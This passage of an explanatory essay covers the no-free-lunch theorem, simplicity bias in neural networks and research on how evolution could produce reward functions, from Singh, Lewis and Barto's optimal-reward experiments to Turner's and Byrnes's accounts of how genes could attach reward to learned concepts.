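Under the "either switch" rule, the lamp is on whenever at least one switch is raised. Under the staircase rule, moving either switch always changes the lamp, as in many houses with a switch at each end of the stairs. Of the 16 ways to assign on or off to the four settings, only these two fit the three observations.

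Whatever the first three observations are, they leave two possibilities that disagree about the fourth setting. A learner that guesses "on" gets one of them right, and so does a learner that guesses "off" or one that tosses a coin and sticks to the result. Across all 16 possibilities, every fixed method of guessing is right 8 times and wrong 8 times.

The no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s, generalises this. Take any finite set of inputs, each with a true label of 0 or 1, and treat every possible labelling as equally likely. Choose any training set that leaves out at least one input. Then for every learning algorithm A, meaning any rule that turns labelled examples into a guess for each input:

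E[error rate of A on the unseen inputs] = ½

E is the average over all the labellings. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example with three yes-or-no features of a bowl of oatmeal (hot, bright, smelly) and a label for whether it tastes good. Once an algorithm has seen the labels for six of the eight possible kinds of bowl, four labellings remain for the other two. Any algorithm gets both right in one of the four, one right in two, and neither right in the last.

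The theorem applies only to unseen inputs. Over all four lamp settings, a learner that remembers its observations will be wrong only one time in eight on average. The theorem also depends on counting each answer as right or wrong. If we label on as 1 and off as 0 and use squared error instead, a learner that answers ½ for the untried setting always has an error of 0.25, while one that answers 0 or 1 averages 0.5 over all the possibilities.

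Much of the dispute concerns the equal weighting. If every labelling is equally likely, the next label is still fifty-fifty whatever a learner has seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, so unsurprisingly no algorithm learns. Wolpert replied that anyone who favours an algorithm must justify a different weighting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert has to justify his own weighting, and that it isn't clear what it would mean for the universe to have a probability distribution over learning problems.

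A weaker result, which needs no weighting, is that for any algorithm that takes only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. A learner that guesses "on" for the lamp fails in a house with staircase wiring, where a learner that guesses "off" succeeds. This shows that every such algorithm has an inductive bias, because it must prefer some generalisations to others that fit the data equally well. It doesn't show that all biases are equally good. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) argues that performance depends on the match between an algorithm and the probabilities of the possible functions. If nine houses in ten have staircase wiring, guessing "off" is right nine times in ten.

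### Is a preference for simplicity enough?

The main reply to the no-free-lunch theorem is that one general bias could work for most things, because the world isn't a random draw from all possible functions. If that reply is wrong, a learner might need a separate bias for each kind of thing, such as lamps, emeralds and oatmeal.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make this case using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very short program. Most strings have no program much shorter than the string itself, and fewer than one random string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. The theorem's equal weighting therefore describes a world in which almost all data are patternless, whereas real data sets and their labels compress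 well. Goldblum and colleagues argue that a flexible learner that prefers simple rules can do well on many unrelated problems.

One of their tests applied networks designed for photographs to tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, with the numbers arranged as if they were pixels. The tables have no spatial structure, but the networks still fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, strongly favoured number sequences with short descriptions. So did untrained language models with random weights, so training data can't be the only source of the preference.

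*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had found something similar in much smaller networks. Researchers repeatedly randomized the weights of a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and recorded which function it computed. Seven such inputs give 128 possible input combinations and 2¹²⁸ possible functions. Every function that came up often was simple, in the sense that its list of outputs compressed well. Many settings of the weights produce the same simple function, so choosing weights at random is very different from choosing functions at random.

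A network's bias toward simple functions depends on its design. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) includes networks whose settings make them increasingly chaotic. In the fully chaotic limit, the bias disappears and every function is equally likely. The no-free-lunch theorem assumes this same equal weighting, so a network in that limit would have no basis for generalising.

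How simple a rule is also depends on the language used to state it. In a language with words for "and", "or" and "not", the "either switch" rule is "first or second", while the staircase rule is longer, "first or second, and not both". But in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, the staircase rule is a + b, and the "either switch" rule is the longer a + b + ab. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the difference in length is never more than a fixed number of bits, which is the number needed to translate between them. That difference can determine which rule counts as simplest when there are only three observations, though it hardly matters when there are a million. Appealing to simplicity therefore doesn't solve Goodman's problem, because "all emeralds are grue" is a simple hypothesis in a language where "grue" is a basic term.

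Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, contrast two arguments for why a model that fits its training data should also do well on new cases. The older one rests on theorems from classical learning theory about classes of models. If a class is too limited to fit just any data, a model from it that fits the training data well will probably also do well on new cases from the same source. Modern networks can fit almost anything, so we learn little about them from these theorems. The newer argument is that training picks out a simple model from the many that fit perfectly. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model to success on new cases, and that the familiar word "simplicity" makes the missing step easy to overlook.

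Goldblum and colleagues do use a bound that applies to individual models. With probability at least 1 − δ:

error on new cases ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

K is the length of the model's description in bits and n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples and δ at 0.05, a model of 100 bits will do at most 6 percentage points worse on new cases than in training, and a model of 1,000 bits at most 19 points worse. But the same proof works for any code that someone fixes before seeing the data, including one that gives short descriptions to grue-like rules. The guarantee comes from having favoured the model in advance. Favouring simple models gives a useful guarantee only if some rule that is short in the chosen code also fits the data. The bound also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, which may not be true of an emerald that nobody could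 examine until after t.

A simplicity bias can even cause errors. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, discuss photographs of water birds, most of which have water in the background. A learner can go by the water, which is easy, or by the bird's features, which is harder but still works when the bird is on land. They treat learning as a search for the shortest total description of the rule plus its mistakes:

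total cost = length of the rule + number of examples × extra bits per example

Suppose the background rule takes 100 bits plus 0.5 extra bits per example, while the bird rule takes 400 bits plus 0.1 per example. The background rule needs fewer bits in total up to 750 examples, and the bird rule needs fewer after that. A third rule takes 2,400 bits and needs no extra bits per example, because it uses clues about where each photograph was taken. After 20,000 examples it needs the fewest bits in total, but it may fail in a new place, so more data can hurt the learner after first helping it.

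Marty and colleagues tested the idea by training networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. They added colours to the images, which were easy for the networks to use, and watermarks, which the networks had to memorise. Both could mislead the networks in new conditions. As the amount of data changed, the networks switched between features much as the calculation predicted. Similarly, *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) examines how the role of simplicity bias differs between types of image task, without assuming that the bias always helps.

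### Where learned similarity comes from

Modern networks don't seem to need a built-in measure of similarity. They convert each image into a list of numbers, and after training, two photographs of the same kind of bird can have similar lists even if hardly any of their pixels match. Quine's spacing of qualities would then be something a network learns.

Two learners train on the same lamp data with the same loss. The first keeps a separate score for each of the four settings. It reduces its loss on the three observations to zero, but its score for the untried setting never changes. The second gives each switch a weight and adds up the weights of the switches that are up. It learns a weight of 1 for each switch, so the total with both up is 2, and it predicts that the lamp will be on. The second learner generalises because the settings share weights. In this sense, two inputs are similar for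 a learner if training on one changes its answer to the other, and the architecture largely determines which inputs are similar.

The review sorter from earlier works the same way. After training on one positive review with two cheerful words, it gives a new review with four cheerful words a 0.61 probability of being positive. It treats the two reviews as similar because somebody decided that it should count cheerful words. A large network finds its own features, but someone still chose how its units connect, how its weights start and how they change.

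The objective also shapes which inputs a network treats as similar. A network trained to name the species in photographs should place a photograph of a water bird on land close to those of other water birds, while one trained on the same photographs to name the background should place it close to pictures of fields. Networks can also carry what they learned from one task to another, so the second task starts with a learned similarity measure. The first task still had to start with a similarity measure that didn't come from an earlier task. Marty and colleagues note that the length of a rule depends on the learning algorithm, which can contain any amount of prior knowledge about the task.

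Designers sometimes build in similarity by limiting what a learner can express. Quine's essay discusses the puzzle that "all ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", but a green leaf hardly seems to be evidence about ravens. *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (JMC, 1987) proposes giving a robot a restricted language in which the second sentence might not exist. The robot would never count leaves as evidence, and it wouldn't need a theory of why they don't count.

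So learning a representation moves the starting bias into the architecture, the training procedure and the objective. The bias can then be much more general than Quine's example suggests, though how specific it is in animals is a separate dispute. Listing which colours and shapes are alike takes a lot of knowledge of the subject, while the networks that handled airline delays used a design intended for photographs. The bias can also vary from one use to the next. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a class of models that the user chooses for the problem. Such an algorithm doesn't need one bias that suits every problem, but somebody still has to supply the class.

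### A bias is not a goal

Quine's argument has the same structure as the regress argument about evaluators, but it shows that a learner needs an inductive bias. An inductive bias ranks generalisations that fit the data equally well, whereas an evaluator ranks what happens as better or worse.

The lamp shows how a bias differs from a goal. Suppose the first switch jams in the up position and the second is down, so the lamp is on. Someone who has settled on the staircase rule will raise the second switch if they want darkness, but leave it alone if they want to read. Someone who wants darkness but has settled on the "either switch" rule will also leave it alone, because they expect the lamp to stay on either way. We can't predict what any of them will do from the bias alone or the goal alone.

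The no-free-lunch theorem is therefore not an argument for innate drives, because a learner could get the bias it needs from a preference for simple rules and have no drives at all. An innate reward also doesn't determine how a learner generalises. The gut critic from the two-lever example can score every drink, but the agent still has to judge whether a new drink that tastes faintly of orange is like the sugary one.

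In practice, designers often put both into one formula. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a standard method that minimises the training error plus a penalty for complexity. The whole sum is an objective, but the penalty serves to favour some generalisations over others. Even the error term is a goal only in a limited sense. A next-word model with a low loss assigns accurate probabilities to "tea" and "coffee", but the loss does not make either drink preferable.

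## How could evolution produce a reward function?

Natural selection can explain why rats find sunflower seeds rewarding, since rats that find them disgusting will usually leave fewer descendants. But this doesn't explain which reward function selection would favour in an animal that still has to learn where the seeds are, or why an animal should have separate rewards for seeds, water and play instead of a single reward for leaving descendants.

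### The optimal reward function

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed a way to say what makes one reward function better than another. Take a learner that is complete except for its reward function. Give it a reward function, let it live a whole life in some environment, and measure its fitness at the end. Do this in many environments and average the results. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average:

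r* = arg max over r in R of E[F(h)], with M drawn from P and h drawn from ⟨A(r), M⟩

- A is the learner, including its learning rule and all its settings, and A(r) is the same learner using the reward function r.
- R is the set of reward functions that this learner could have.
- M is an environment, and P says how likely each environment is.
- h is the history of one lifetime, meaning everything the learner observes and does. The brackets ⟨A(r), M⟩ stand for the learner living in that environment, which can turn out differently by chance.
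- F is the fitness function, which turns a whole history into one number.
- E is the average over environments and over chance events within a life, and "arg max" picks the reward function that makes this average highest.

The learner never receives its fitness, F(h). It tries to increase its reward, and the reward function affects fitness only by shaping what the learner learns to do.

The set R of reward functions includes a fitness-based one, which rewards the learner exactly when its fitness goes up. The optimal reward function in R therefore can't do worse than the fitness-based one. This is true by definition, so experiments are needed to find out how much better the optimal one can do.

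### Water, boxes and worms

In the first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. One corner had food and another had water, and these locations changed from one life to the next. Each meal satisfied the agent's hunger for one step and added one point to its fitness. Drinking added no points, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 on each step.

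Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst. This was the best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. It penalises thirst by 0.04 per step, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Since a drink lasts ten steps on average, it saves the agent about 0.4 in penalties, a little less than the reward for a meal. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, and performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04. With much larger penalties, the agent drank so often that it ate too little.

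Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the task with genetic programming, which varies and selects small computer programs. The evolved programs led to higher fitness than the best of the 3,240 reward functions, because the search wasn't limited to a fixed list of values. Letting the programs use up to four irrelevant random numbers as inputs slowed the search only a little.

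The second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box contained food, which escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did in that time could add to its fitness. Out of 54,000 reward functions, the best gave 0.3 or 0.5 for having just eaten, −0.01 for being hungry while a box was half open, and −0.05 for being hungry otherwise. A box was half open only just after the agent had opened it, so opening a box reduced a hungry agent's penalty even when the box was empty.

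With this reward, the agent spent the first half of its life running between the boxes and opening them, which Singh and colleagues compare to play. When food appeared, it could immediately eat at nearly its full rate. An agent with the best fitness-based reward only then began to learn that opening boxes led to food. Even later, it mostly waited beside one box for the lid to close, though visiting both would have brought more meals. Some reward functions made the agent open the boxes even more often, but it didn't take the time to eat.

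The gap was widest in a third experiment, which had three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. The agent could see the worm only from the same square. Whenever the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The reward function was a weighted sum of two terms, one for eating and one for doing something the agent hadn't done recently. The second term was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. An action repeated after one step earns 0, and one repeated after ten steps earns 0.9.

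| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on not repeating itself | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| No reward (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent with the fitness-based reward typically ate one worm and then got stuck. It planned with a model it had learned from experience, and the model's predictions depended only on what the agent could currently observe. The model therefore predicted food where the agent had found it before, although the next worm was always somewhere else. Random movement worked far better. The best reward function worked better still because it kept the agent searching one corridor after another throughout its life.

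These experiments searched lists of candidate rewards, with no inheritance or mutation except in Niekum's version. The researchers also chose what the rewards could depend on. In the worm experiment, they included a term for not repeating an action because they expected exploration to help, so the search only had to find its weight. The experiments show that a reward can produce higher fitness than a direct copy of fitness does, but they don't show that evolution would find such a reward.

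### Why fitness is a poor thing to reward

A simple fitness-based reward would be good enough if learners had unlimited time, an unchanging world, and a learning rule that was certain to find the best policy, but real learners have none of these.

Suppose births are the only reward, and a good meal makes a birth possible 1,000 steps later. Under the simple update rule described earlier, value moves back one step each time the animal goes through the same sequence, as it did from the cheese to the sound and then to the light. The animal would need about 1,000 births before the meal gained any value. Faster learning rules exist, but an animal that reproduces a few times in its life still has very little to learn from if only births are rewarded, whereas a reward for eating arrives 1,000 steps earlier and many times a day.

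In the worm experiment, by contrast, more time wouldn't have helped the agent with the fitness-based reward, because it was already following the best plan its faulty model allowed. A reward for exploring made up for the fault in the model. The best reward function therefore depends on the learner as well as on the world, and a learner with a better memory would need a different one.

Shaping rewards are extra rewards that speed up learning without changing which policy is best in the end. They are limited because their effect fades as the agent learns. In the box experiment, the effect could have faded before the food arrived, and in the worm experiment, the agent needed a lasting change in its goal.

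What evolution builds in also depends on how much environments vary. If food were always in the same corner, selection could build in the route and the agent would have nothing to learn. When the location changes from life to life, no fixed route works, but "food is good" and "thirst is bad" remain true. The reward function can encode these two facts while each agent learns its own route.

Animals seem to have rewards that are only distantly connected to reproduction. Hungry rats will sometimes explore a new space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to do it. Monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Exploration keeps its appeal even when no food follows, which suggests that it isn't rewarding only because it once led to food. A reward learned that way should lose its appeal when the food stops coming, as the sound did for the mouse.

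### Evaluators that evolved

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether a creature could learn with natural selection as its only feedback. Their simulated creatures inherited one network for choosing actions and another for training it, a design that Batali and Grundy later borrowed. Populations that both evolved and learned survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations that did only one.

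The evaluation was fairly easy to evolve, however, because the evaluating network only had to rate more "health" and more "energy" as better. As Batali and Grundy point out, the network received signals for both quantities, which determined which creatures died and which reproduced.

Batali and Grundy removed that help. Their agents received only the number of their current state, one of sixteen, written in binary. Each state added −1, 0 or 1 to an agent's fitness, and each of the four actions led to another state by a fixed rule. The agents had no information in advance about which states were good.

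The researchers built three worlds of this kind. In "count-flip", an action flips one binary digit of the state's number, and fitness depends on how many digits are 1. In "mod-inc", an action adds 0, 1, 2 or 3 to the number, and fitness depends on the number's remainder when divided by 3. In "small-world", fitness repeats every four states, while the effects of the actions follow a cycle of three.

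Each population had 60 agents. The table compares agents that couldn't learn with agents that visited every state 100 or 500 times and learned as they went. It gives the average fitness per action after 200 generations, over ten runs:

| World | No learning | 100 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-flip | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Mod-inc | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Small-world | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

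Learning clearly helped only in small-world. A second design of agent gained nothing from learning even there, and a third gained only with 500 rounds. Learners start at a disadvantage because their early mistakes count against them. In small-world, simple rules determine which states are good and where actions lead, but the best action in each state is hard to work out because it depends on both. Evolution could supply the rule for which states are good, and learning could supply the rule for where actions lead. In the other two worlds, dividing the task this way made it no easier.

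Even in small-world, the evolved evaluators were inaccurate. Their scores had a correlation of about 0.7 with the states' true fitness. In one agent the researchers examined, some of the errors were useful. Its evaluator ranked states 2, 10 and 14 among the best, with scores of 0.99, 1.00 and 0.75, though all three have a fitness of 0.

State 12 shows how this helped. None of its four actions leads to a state with a fitness of 1. Two lead to state 13, which has a fitness of −1; one leads to state 14; and one leads to state 15, which also has a fitness of 0. Only a score above 0.5 counts as correct, so if the evaluator had given every mediocre state a low score, all four actions would have counted as wrong, and the agent would have had little reason to avoid state 13. Because state 14 scored 0.75, the agent learned to go there. The exaggerated score made up for a learning rule that treated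 every action as either right or wrong, much as the reward for exploring made up for a bad model in the worm experiment.

Evolution could also build in the behaviour itself instead of improving the evaluator. In one set of runs in small-world, agents of the 400th generation did better at birth than agents of the 20th generation did after 100 rounds of learning. Behaviour that early generations had to learn had become largely innate, an effect Baldwin predicted in 1896.

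Batali and Grundy then gave every newborn a random action network, so that agents could improve only by learning. Fitness fell, but in the design that had gained nothing from learning, the evaluators became more accurate than before. Selection improves an evaluator only to the extent that the agent's behaviour depends on it, so if an animal inherits good reflexes, selection does little to make its rewards accurate.

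### Births and deaths instead of a score

In the simulations with boxes and sixteen-state worlds, a program calculated each agent's fitness and used it to choose among reward functions or parents. Kanagawa and Doya (2024) omitted this step in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth*. Their agents moved around a flat enclosure, gained energy by eating and lost it by moving or just staying alive. An agent with more energy was more likely to have a child and less likely to die at any moment. Old age also raised the risk of death.

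Each agent's reward at each step was:

reward = (food weight × food eaten) + 0.01 × (movement weight × force used)

A child inherited its parent's two weights, with small random changes and an occasional large one, but nothing its parent had learned. All the weights started near zero and could range from −10 to 10. The simulation ran for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations.

In all five runs, nearly all the final agents had a positive food weight, usually above 4, even though nothing in the program specified that food was good. The movement weight was slightly negative in three runs, which makes sense because movement costs energy. In the other two it was strongly positive, so agents found movement itself rewarding. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that this helps newborns, which have never eaten and would otherwise have no reason to move, but it probably wastes energy in adults that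 already know how to find food.

The results depended on how hard it was to survive. In a smaller enclosure, where food was denser, the food weight rose only slightly and the movement weight showed no clear trend, probably because agents could survive with almost any reward function. When the food kept moving from corner to corner, the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs.

Conditions could also be too hard for the population to survive. It died out in all ten test runs when movement used twice as much energy, and in five when movement used 50% more. The researchers chose gentler settings so that evolution would have time to work. Evolution isn't certain to produce a good reward function, because the population may die out first.

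Some of the rewards that evolved were wrong. In a version with two kinds of food, one of them poisonous, most runs ended with a positive reward for the poison, though agents lost energy by eating it. They survived because ordinary food gave them a larger reward. In another version, the second food provided only a fifth as much energy as ordinary food, and its reward varied from negative to positive. Only the reward for ordinary food was reliable. Selection seems to set the reward that matters most to survival and leave lesser ones to vary, even when better values for them exist.

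*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) adds predators to this kind of simulation. The case for an innate reward is especially strong here, because an animal killed in its first encounter with a predator can't update its value function afterward. Prey commonly evolved a negative reward for seeing a predator. In some runs, they instead evolved positive rewards for seeing both predators and other prey, and the reward for seeing other prey kept them in groups.

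Prey did not evolve a fear of pitfalls, which stayed in one place and caused damage without killing. The researchers take this as a sign that active hunting may be a main source of fear. But the predators both moved and killed, so either difference could explain the result. Testing pitfalls that always kill would show which one mattered.

All these simulations gave the reward function a ready-made signal for "food" or "predator". A separate problem is how genes could pick out such things in a brain that has not yet encountered them.

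### Why care about food as well as offspring?

Economists have a similar puzzle about preferences. If evolution favours whoever leaves the most offspring, people could want only offspring and treat food as a means to that end. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, explain why they don't, using a model in which people reason perfectly from what they know but lack some relevant information.

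Some facts stay the same for thousands of generations, such as the importance of fatty food as a source of energy. Natural selection can adapt a species to these facts, which an individual would find hard to discover. Other facts are local, such as where the prey is today, and only the individual can find them out. Rayo and Robson describe this as a problem of delegation. "Nature", their metaphor for the result of a long process of trial and error, has the old information and chooses a utility function, a measure of how much the individual wants each outcome. The individual then uses the local information to choose an action.

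Suppose that the best number of portions of fatty food is σ, which nobody knows exactly. An individual who eats x portions has a fitness of:

y = −(x − σ)²

Nature's estimate of σ is s = 10 and the individual's own estimate is t = 6. Both are right on average, but Nature's is three times as precise, meaning that its errors have a third of the variance. The best estimate from both together gives Nature's a weight of λ = 0.75:

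x* = λs + (1 − λ)t = 7.5 + 1.5 = 9

An individual who cares only about offspring, and doesn't know Nature's estimate, will eat 6 portions. Rayo and Robson show that the individual will choose correctly with this utility function instead:

U = y − (λ / (1 − λ)) × (x − s)²

With λ = 0.75, the second term is 3 × (x − 10)². It acts as an appetite for about 10 portions that has nothing to do with offspring. The individual weighs it against a personal judgement of what is good for fitness:

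| Portions | Cost by own judgement, (x − 6)² | Cost to appetite, 3(x − 10)² | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| 8 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 9 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The total is lowest at 9 portions, the best choice given everything that either party knows. (The table omits the uncertainty about σ because it adds the same amount to every row.) The individual can choose 9 portions without knowing why 10 would be good. Eating 6 portions instead of 9 would lower expected fitness by 3² = 9.

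The strength of the appetite depends on the relative precision of the two estimates. If they were equally precise, λ would be 0.5 and the appetite would have a third of the weight it has here. If the individual's estimate were perfect, the appetite would disappear and only offspring would count. Rayo and Robson give the example of hikers on Baffin Island, who worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are more dangerous overall because hikers meet so many of them. A built-in fear of polar bears rarely keeps hikers from doing anything worthwhile, but they often have good reasons to cross a river, so their own judgement has to count for more there.

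The appetite takes the place of a belief. If individuals were born knowing Nature's estimate and its precision, a desire for offspring alone would also lead them to choose 9 portions. Rayo and Robson dismiss this as unrealistic. For example, people aren't born knowing that a partner's immune system affects their children's health, but partners with compatible immune systems seem to smell good to them. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, similarly concluded that someone who fully understood how the world works would do strictly better wanting only descendants than also wanting food and sex.

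The model doesn't show that evolution had to work this way. An animal could also inherit some knowledge as a bias in how it learns, or as fixed responses, and Rayo and Robson concede that evolution may have used appetites by historical accident. The model also assumes that the conditions that shaped these appetites still hold. In rich countries with contraception and plentiful fat, the same appetites can lower fitness.

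A programmer can reward simulated agents directly for the survival of their genes, as *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes. One version rewards an agent at every step for each living agent, in proportion to the share of genes they have in common, so a relative with three quarters of the same genes adds 0.75 per step. Another rewards births and penalizes deaths on the same scale. The program can compare genomes and count survivors exactly, whereas an animal has to recognize relatives by signs such as smell or growing up in the same nest. Such agents would still have to discover that eating helps, which an animal with an evolved appetite doesn't need to learn.

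### Selection has no goal of its own

The formula for the optimal reward function includes a fitness function to be maximised, which makes evolution look like another learner with its own standard. If it were, we could ask where that standard came from, and the regress would start again.

In the box and worm experiments, the researchers set the standard by deciding that each meal was worth one point. Nobody sets a standard in natural selection. Kanagawa and Doya's simulation is a better model of natural selection, because agents with some reward weights had more children before they died, which made those weights more common. No part of the program compared the agents or favored a large population over a small one. The researchers did write the rules for birth and death, but those rules only determined what happened to an agent with a given age and energy. An observer can calculate the fitness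 of each reward function afterwards, but the process doesn't use that number, just as Hebb's rule doesn't use the quantity that a mathematician can show it raises.

Selection also doesn't reliably maximise anything. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, stress that organisms only need to be good enough to survive and reproduce, and that gene frequencies also change by chance. The positive reward for poison, for example, was a flaw not bad enough to disappear.

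Evolution might not always produce a reward function in the strict sense, because many bodily needs are limits to stay within rather than quantities to increase. Suppose a day of foraging brings 10 units of food and a 2 per cent risk of death, a day in the burrow brings neither, and an animal must keep its average daily risk to 1 per cent. Its best policy is to forage on half of its days, chosen at random. No single reward function makes this policy better than both always foraging and never foraging. If foraging gives more reward than staying home, the animal should always forage, and if it gives less, the animal should never forage. If the rewards are equal, every mixture is equally good. This argument requires a limit on average risk and an animal that can't keep track of which days it has foraged, since one that remembers could alternate. Still, it shows that a built-in evaluator could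 consist of several limits instead of one number to maximise.

Hamidi and Deacon's main objection is that appealing to evolution only moves the explanation one level deeper. Reinforcement learning takes the reward as given. Theories of bodily regulation trace it to the levels of temperature, water and energy that a body maintains, and then attribute those levels to evolution. But evolution itself requires things that already maintain and copy themselves, and Hamidi and Deacon call the whole series a regress.

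Hamidi and Deacon look for an answer in chemistry. Many processes that create order use up what keeps them going, as a candle flame does. Hamidi and Deacon describe a hypothetical system, called an autogen, made of two such processes. In one, catalysts speed up each other's production. In the other, molecules assemble themselves into a shell. The catalysts also produce the material for the shell, so shells tend to form around them. A closed shell stops the catalysts from drifting apart, and if it breaks, the reactions can start again and build a new one. Each process prevents the other from running down. Hamidi and Deacon argue that this is the simplest thing that can succeed or fail on its own behalf, and that heredity and evolution could develop from it. They say they have not shown how such a process would start evolution in a brain, and that the idea is a necessary part of a theory of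 agency but far from a complete theory.

Even if they are right that evolution needs this kind of explanation, the regress argument can still stop at evolution. The argument was about learned standards, and selection isn't learned, so it needs no earlier standard to guide it. Selection does need a cause, as does the chemistry that came before it, but we can explain the gut critic's preference for sugar without tracing those causes all the way back.

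Hamidi and Deacon ask a different question, which is what makes a goal an agent's own. In their view, a robot that gets its reward function from an engineer has only borrowed its goals, and replacing that reward with a general one for curiosity would still be borrowing. This doesn't affect the regress argument, because a borrowed reward can still guide learning. Their own stopping point also contains no evaluator, since the shell either holds or breaks and nothing scores the result.

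The regress would return if reward functions evolved inside a brain during a single lifetime, a possibility that Hamidi and Deacon raise. Some neuroscientists suggest that patterns of neural activity copy themselves from one part of the brain to another with small variations, and that better patterns spread. These patterns could include reward functions. But in the model that Hamidi and Deacon describe in most detail, a pattern spreads according to how good a solution it has produced to a problem, so something in the brain must already be able to tell good solutions from bad ones.

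## How can a genome attach reward to things it has never encountered?

Kanagawa and Doya's simulated agents had a ready-made signal for food, but an animal's genes must also build a way to detect it. For some rewards this looks feasible. Sugar is a chemical, so genes can build a receptor for it on the tongue and connect the receptor to the neurons that signal reward.

People also care about things they have no receptor for, such as whether others think well of them. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever discussed this desire in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He feels strongly that it is innate, but no sense organ detects social standing. The brain has to work it out from many pieces of information, and Sutskever raised the puzzle of how genes could attach a reward to the result, which isn't clear. He also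 thinks these social desires evolved quite recently, which makes the puzzle harder, and he said he knew of no good hypothesis.

He guessed that genes could attach a reward to whatever fires at certain coordinates in the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, because each region is in roughly the same place in most people. He rejected this idea because in children who have had half of their brain removed, the usual regions all end up in the remaining half. If regions can move that far, fixed coordinates can't explain a desire that nearly everyone has.

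### No fixed address for a learned concept

Suppose engineers want an AI system to value trees, so they plan to reward it according to how many trees it believes there are. Its concept of a tree will form during training, somewhere among a huge number of connections, and the engineers can't write a program in advance that will find it. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that the same problem applies to genes. People form a concept of death during their lives, and the neurons that will represent it aren't fixed in advance. Genes therefore can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening. For the same reason, they can't directly reward or punish thoughts about family, infidelity or who has higher status.

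A genome can attach reward to signals from the sense organs because they arrive at predictable places. Turner accepts that genes could wire a detector for cute faces to cells in the retina and have it trigger a reward.

Concepts might still form at predictable positions relative to one another, with edges next to shapes and people a little further on. Turner replies that the brains of people born blind develop very different functional areas. A circuit wired to the usual relative position of the concept of a person would miss that concept in a blind person. Blind people still care about others, so either no such circuit exists or it isn't what makes people care.

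Turner first estimated a less than 4 per cent chance that evolution had found some other way to detect such thoughts. Turner raised the estimate to about 8 per cent after a conversation with another researcher, then later lowered it to 3 per cent, partly because of an argument from the 1950s about newly hatched chicks. Research had traced the chicks' pecking, which Konrad Lorenz had called innate, to movements that develop inside the egg. The argument is a reason not to use "innate" as an explanation, but it has little to do with where the brain stores concepts, so it supports Turner's view only indirectly.

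There is a strong case that genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent a particular concept. But they might not need to if they could build a mechanism that finds those neurons once the concept has formed.

### Two subsystems with separate senses

The most detailed proposal of this kind comes from Steve Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes divides the brain according to which parts "learn from scratch", producing outputs that are useless at first and become useful only through experience. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain and includes the cortex, the striatum, the amygdala and the cerebellum. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and genes specify most of what it does. For example, when an animal is underfed, one group of neurons in the hypothalamus makes it feel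 hungry, makes food rewarding, lowers its fertility and dulls its pain.

On this view, the steering subsystem contains the built-in evaluators and sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. Squirrels and people can have similar learning machinery but learn very different things, because squirrels get a reward for burying nuts and people get one for social success. Byrnes says this example is oversimplified.

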